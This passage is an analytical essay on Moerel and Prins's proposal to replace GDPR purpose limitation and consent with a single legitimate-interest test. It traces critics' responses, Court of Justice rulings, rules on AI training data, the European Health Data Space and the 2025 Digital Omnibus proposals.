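The EU Charter's rule on specified purposes, in Article 8(2), is still an obstacle to the single test. Kamara and De Hert (2018) explain in *Understanding the Balancing Act Behind the Legitimate Interest of the Controller Ground* that ordinary EU legislation may not depart from the article's conditions, because the Charter ranks above it. Moerel and Prins see their test as a form of the fairness that the same article requires. Consent may be a smaller obstacle. The article allows either consent or another legitimate basis laid down by law, so legislators could perhaps stop using consent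 without amending the Charter. The special categories would be the easiest to abolish, since neither the Charter nor the treaties mention them.

In the meantime, Moerel and Prins advise companies to use the test as an internal protocol. A company would put every use and reuse of data through one standard assessment covering all the criteria for legitimate interest and compatible reuse, and record the result. This would also help it document its processing and show that it is lawful, as the GDPR requires. But the protocol can't replace the legal tests, so for now companies could adopt only the stricter parts of the proposal. If the brain-scan project passes the assessment but the hospitals have no specific legal ground for sharing health data, they still can't lawfully share them.

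Moerel and Prins think that in the long run the single test will prove neither strict nor flexible enough. They would then allow all processing unless it is unfair, let courts work out what counts as unfair, as courts did with misleading advertising, and compensate people without requiring them to prove fault.

This comes close to the use-based system that Moerel and Prins reject. They even explain both systems with the same comparison to advertising law. One difference is that a court could find the collection itself unfair, and companies would still have to weigh interests to avoid breaking the law. But enforcement would begin only after a company had collected the data.

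## How critics, courts and lawmakers responded

Legal scholars and regulators had defended purpose limitation against earlier attempts to weaken it, and Moerel and Prins answer four of their objections. Two of the critics they cite, Colette Cuijpers and Nadya Purtova, also commented on a draft of the paper.

### The four objections

Critics argue that purpose limitation is a separate legal standard, because a company's purpose has to comply with the law in the broadest sense. They add that it binds the company before it collects any data, whereas legitimate interest only requires it to justify itself afterwards. Moerel and Prins reply by citing the Article 29 Working Party's view that both requirements already apply to legitimate interest, and that companies have to weigh interests in advance and on the facts of the case.

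In principle that answers both objections, but outsiders can't easily check when a company weighed its interest against theirs. A company has to tell people its purpose when it collects their data, so they can compare that statement with what it does later. Under the GDPR it also has to tell them which interest it is pursuing, but not how it weighed that interest against theirs, so it could write the weighing down after the first complaint. The Working Party recommended documenting the weighing, but only as good practice and "where appropriate".

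The other two objections are that an open norm gives companies too little certainty, and that companies are the first to apply it. Moerel and Prins answer these briefly because they think the same is true today. Companies already define their own purposes and choose their own legal grounds, and regulators mostly check afterwards. Courts would gradually clarify what the norm requires.

This shows at most that self-assessment would be no more common than it is now. Mistakes would have more serious consequences, though. A company that misjudges the balance today may still be constrained by the rules on reuse or on health data, which the single test would remove. Publishing the assessment would therefore have to be the main check on companies, yet in this part of their paper Moerel and Prins write only that a company should "preferably" publish it.

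Moerel and Prins were optimistic to rely on the courts in 2016. In *De AVG anno 2025*, an assessment of the GDPR, Kranenborg and Verhey (2025) recall that there was hardly any case law under the old Dutch statute, but report that a large body of it has developed since 2018. Moerel and Prins were therefore partly right. But companies had to wait until October 2024, almost thirty years after the Directive introduced the ground, for the Court of Justice to settle whether a purely commercial interest can be legitimate.

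### Van der Sloot: the rules are fine, companies ignore them

In 2017 the privacy scholar Bart van der Sloot published a 23-page criticism, *Het gegevensbeschermingsrecht op de schop* (roughly, "Overhauling data protection law"), in a Dutch human rights journal. In the passages that Moerel and Prins quote in their reply, he argues that few people really believe a click on "OK" is enough to make data processing lawful. He says existing law already rejects such consent because it isn't free, specific or informed, and that purpose limitation and data minimisation would still apply even if consent were valid. If some companies do believe mechanical clicks are enough, he favours an information campaign. He suspects that most of them understand the rules and don't want to follow them, and he asks for more than anecdotal evidence to the contrary.

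Moerel and Prins don't provide that evidence. They reply that unwillingness was part of their argument all along, because the present system encourages companies to undermine the rules on purpose. They draw on the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who argue that companies that don't exploit people's ignorance are at a disadvantage to competitors that do. As long as the law demands consent for everything, companies will design their requests so that everyone has to click "OK". Moerel and Prins also quote the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that people who have to make choices everywhere lose autonomy because they can't concentrate on the choices they care about. Moerel and Prins think people would be better off if the law allowed some uses of their data without consent and prohibited others outright.

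The argument about competition is stronger than the report's argument about complexity, but if companies break the rules deliberately, simpler rules won't stop them. Competition would also reward a company for weighing its own interests generously, just as it rewards a pushy consent request. Moerel and Prins therefore need strict enforcement as much as Van der Sloot does. The single test might still make enforcement easier, because a regulator can more readily examine one written weighing of interests than find out whether millions of clicks were voluntary.

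Moerel and Prins object to Van der Sloot's description of their proposal as a radical overhaul. They divide the debate into people who expect the GDPR to work, people who want a different approach within the existing framework, and people who want to start from something else entirely, and they place themselves in the second group. They point out that legitimate interest is an existing norm and that their test keeps people's rights and companies' duties materially intact.

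Moerel and Prins's claim that their test fully incorporates the existing regime is hard to accept, because the test would allow a brain-scan project that the existing regime forbids. Their proposal would also abolish purpose limitation as a separate rule, which would require amending the Charter, and it would abolish the special categories. They do have a fair complaint against Van der Sloot, who accuses them of throwing away the protection of purpose limitation but doesn't discuss their comparison of the two tests.

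Van der Sloot's position is closer to Moerel and Prins's than the exchange suggests, because they all want to take the burden of protecting privacy off individuals. In his dissertation he argued that privacy should be an obligation on organisations as well as a right of citizens, according to Univers, in *Privacy is a right, but it should be a duty too*. They disagree about whether companies should follow fixed principles or weigh the interests themselves.

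Kranenborg and Verhey later concluded that the GDPR's shortcomings lie in how national legislators, regulators and courts have carried it out, and not necessarily in the regulation itself. That is close to Van der Sloot's position, though Kranenborg works for the European Commission's legal service and is not a disinterested judge of EU legislation. Kranenborg and Verhey also report that many people still find the law complex and sometimes needlessly burdensome, as Moerel and Prins had predicted. They add that organisations often fail to use the room that open norms leave them, or read those norms more strictly than necessary and say that the GDPR doesn't allow something. This is a reason to doubt the single test that Moerel and Prins propose, because a law consisting mainly of one open norm could make both habits worse.

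### Van Eijk and Hildebrandt

Nico van Eijk reviewed the report in the *Nederlands Juristenblad*, a Dutch law journal, in 2016, and wanted to move further away from existing privacy law than the report did. As Moerel and Prins quote him, many questions about personal data are probably better treated first as matters of product liability, fair trading and consumer protection. He gave the example of the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects personal data largely through a general ban on unfair commercial practices.

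Moerel and Prins reply that they also favour an open norm, but one that data protection law already contains. The difference is smaller than it looks, because they also expect to end up with a general ban on unfair processing. Consumer law would suit pay-how-you-drive insurance, where a customer buys a product and may get a bad deal. It would be less help to the contacts of someone who uses the flu app, because those contacts haven't bought anything.

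Moerel and Prins count Mireille Hildebrandt and Van der Sloot among those who expect the GDPR to deliver the protection it promises. But Hildebrandt, who wrote the report on criminal law for the same meeting, was writing about the state, and Moerel and Prins don't propose their test for the state. Someone could defend strict purpose limits for the police and still accept the single test for a web shop.

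### A forecast made after a defeat

Moerel and Prins predicted that in the longer term the law would develop broadly as they had outlined. They gave no date and didn't say what would prove them wrong. Legitimate interest could become more important without replacing any other rule, so the forecast is confirmed only where that test takes over another rule's function.

Moerel and Prins had supported the Council's proposal to allow the reuse of personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one, but it had failed by the time they wrote. The Commission's draft had already allowed such reuse on a new legal ground other than legitimate interest, and the Council added legitimate interest in June 2015. The Dutch minister of security and justice defended the proposal in a letter to parliament, writing that society would otherwise lose the benefits of information technology. Some 65 non-governmental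 organisations told the Commission's president that it would reduce protection below the level of the 1995 Directive.

Moerel and Prins took some encouragement from this, because both the Commission and the Council had seen a need for reuse that the original purpose didn't cover. They also cited the CPB, the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, which was willing to let companies drop purpose limitation under certain conditions. But the CPB wanted a standard contract through which people could consent to reuse, and Moerel and Prins distrusted that kind of consent. They also disliked the Council's draft, which would have added another test and covered only reuse by the same company, so the hospitals still couldn't have given their scans to the start-up.

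Legislators considered a version of the idea that had support from governments, and rejected it. This counts against the forecast, at least in the short run.

### The Court of Justice

In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice considered how Facebook combined data about its users from other websites and apps. Meta relied on its contract with users, among other grounds. The Court held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to the contract's purpose, and doubted that personalised content met that standard. On legitimate interest, it held that users of a free social network can't reasonably expect the company to use their data for personalised advertising without consent, so their interests override the company's.

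Some of this ruling is what Moerel and Prins wanted. The Court stopped Meta from using a contract to avoid weighing interests, and its own weighing was strict. It also considered Meta's market power when deciding whether consent is free. Users must be able to refuse processing that the service doesn't need, and Meta must offer them an equivalent alternative, if necessary for an appropriate fee.

On the main point, though, the judgment contradicts the forecast. The Court left Meta needing consent, which remains an independent legal ground, and made that consent harder to obtain. It also read the special categories broadly. If a company collects a set of data in one go and a single item is sensitive, the stricter rules apply to the whole set. This extended the regime that Moerel and Prins wanted to abolish. Van der Sloot could fairly cite the case as evidence that the existing law, when enforced,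 can deal with bad consent.

The Dutch regulator fined the national tennis association, the KNLTB, €525,000 for selling members' contact details to a sports shop and a lottery company for marketing. The regulator held that an interest is legitimate only if the law itself recognises it. In October 2024 the Court rejected that view, ruling that a commercial interest can be legitimate as long as it isn't unlawful.

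The judgment made the legitimate-interest ground easier to invoke and removed an obstacle to the single test, which could hardly have worked for companies if the Dutch regulator had won. But the Court pointed out that the association could have told its members beforehand and asked their permission to pass on their details. That would have intruded on them less, so the sale might fail the necessity step. The Court left the final decision to the court in Amsterdam.

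The Court moved more clearly towards Moerel and Prins's position on enforcement. Kranenborg and Verhey describe another judgment of October 2024, in which the Court allowed national laws that let competitors sue each other over GDPR breaches as unfair commercial practices. The Court has also broadly interpreted interest groups' right to bring cases. Moerel and Prins had asked for both kinds of lawsuit, although neither depends on the single test.

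### Training AI on people's data

The best support for the forecast in "Privacy for the Homo Digitalis" is the training of AI models on personal data. Kranenborg and Verhey consider this practice hard to reconcile with purpose limitation and data minimisation, as Moerel and Prins had said of big data in general. Regulators have mostly dealt with the problem through legitimate interest.

Moerel described a change in regulators' position in *EU Digital Omnibus amendments to GDPR to facilitate AI training* (2026), an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In 2019 the British and Hamburg regulators held that a service provider's further use of its users' data was incompatible with the original purpose and required an opt-in. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that legitimate interest can justify developing and using an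 AI model if the company passes the usual three-step test. In May 2025 the Irish regulator accepted Meta's plan to train its models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta had agreed to give users a clearer notice, more time and an easier form for objecting, and to filter both the training data and the output. Two days later a court in Cologne refused to stop the training.

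Moerel concludes that European regulators now more or less agree that a company may train AI on its own users' content if it takes safeguards and lets people opt out. This slightly overstates the agreement, since the Dutch regulator had serious concerns about similar plans by LinkedIn and considered the legal question undecided. Still, regulators who used to demand prior consent for a new use of data now mostly accept a weighing of interests. As in the brain-scan case, people can opt out and the company is restricted in what it does with the data.

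The old tests still apply, however. Meta had to prepare a legitimate-interest assessment, an impact assessment and a separate assessment of whether the new use was compatible with the old one, rather than the single assessment Moerel and Prins had wanted.

### Hospital data

EU legislators have since written rules that cover a case very like the brain-scan one. The European Health Data Space regulation entered into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on reusing health data apply from March 2029. A company will be able to apply for access to patient data from many hospitals to train a medical algorithm. It will work with the data in a secure environment and may not take personal data out. Patients can opt out, and nobody may use the data to raise someone's insurance premium or refuse them cover.

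The regulation reaches an outcome close to the one Moerel and Prins defended, but by almost the opposite method. Legislators listed permitted and prohibited purposes and required a public body to approve each application in advance, which Moerel and Prins had argued against. The regulation therefore does not support their forecast about the test. It also suggests that legislators can permit useful research without abolishing purpose limitation for everyone else.

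### The Commission's proposals of 2025

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package contained two separate regulations, as the law firm Freshfields explained in *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025). The one amending the GDPR and the cookie rules is still only a proposal. The other amends the AI Act and has been in force since July, after the Council gave it final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

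The GDPR proposal would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI if they adopt extra safeguards and give everyone an unconditional right to opt out. It would also let them process sensitive data that remain in a training set despite efforts to keep them out. The proposal supports the forecast more than anything else a legislator has proposed since 2015, because it would give legitimate interest a larger role in the GDPR and loosen the rules on special categories. But both changes would apply only to AI, and consent, contract and purpose limitation would remain.

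Moerel nevertheless thinks that both changes, the opt-out and the exemption for leftover sensitive data, "miss the mark". Moerel argues that an opt-out makes sense when a company trains on its own users' data, but not when it collects data from the whole internet. That would take a worldwide register of objections, and anyone who forgot to sign up would lose protection. The exemption doesn't fit because developers leave some sensitive data in deliberately, since a useful model should know, for example, that the Pope is Catholic. These objections are consistent with the 2016 report, in which an opt-out is one possible safeguard and never a substitute for weighing the interests involved.

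The think tank CERRE, in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), also criticised the proposal for leaving out the interests of third parties, not defining the "operation" of AI, and allowing member states to bring back a consent requirement. The first omission makes the proposal narrower than the existing legitimate-interest ground, which covers third-party interests such as a hospital's interest in a start-up's algorithm.

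The Commission also proposed changing the rule on purpose limitation and further processing, as Kennedys note in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. Reusing data for scientific research would count as compatible with the original purpose without the usual check, even if the research also had a commercial aim. That might help the brain-scan start-up, but it widens an exception for research and leaves the rule in place for other uses.

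The Commission wanted to reduce what it called "consent fatigue" over cookies, a concern close to Moerel and Prins's complaint about routine clicking. It proposed letting browsers pass on a person's choices automatically. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026) that, under the version the Council later agreed, a website wouldn't need consent for cookies necessary to provide a service, measure its audience or keep a device secure. The browser settings and the exemption for audience measurement both match what Moerel and Prins had wanted. Here too, legislators would fix the exceptions in advance instead of asking each website to weigh interests, and tracking for advertising would still require consent.

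None of these sources traces the proposals to the 2016 report. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, the Commission promoted the package as a way to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. Moerel and Prins, by contrast, argued mainly that people needed better protection.

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. It kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, and added safeguards for the use of sensitive data in AI training. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), called the result "digital expropriation" of Europeans for the benefit of AI companies, a complaint similar to the protests in 2015. By then, members of the European Parliament had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS, in *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them on privacy. White explains that negotiations can begin only once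 Parliament has agreed its own position, which it had not done by late October. The Council's 2015 proposal on reuse was dropped during such negotiations.
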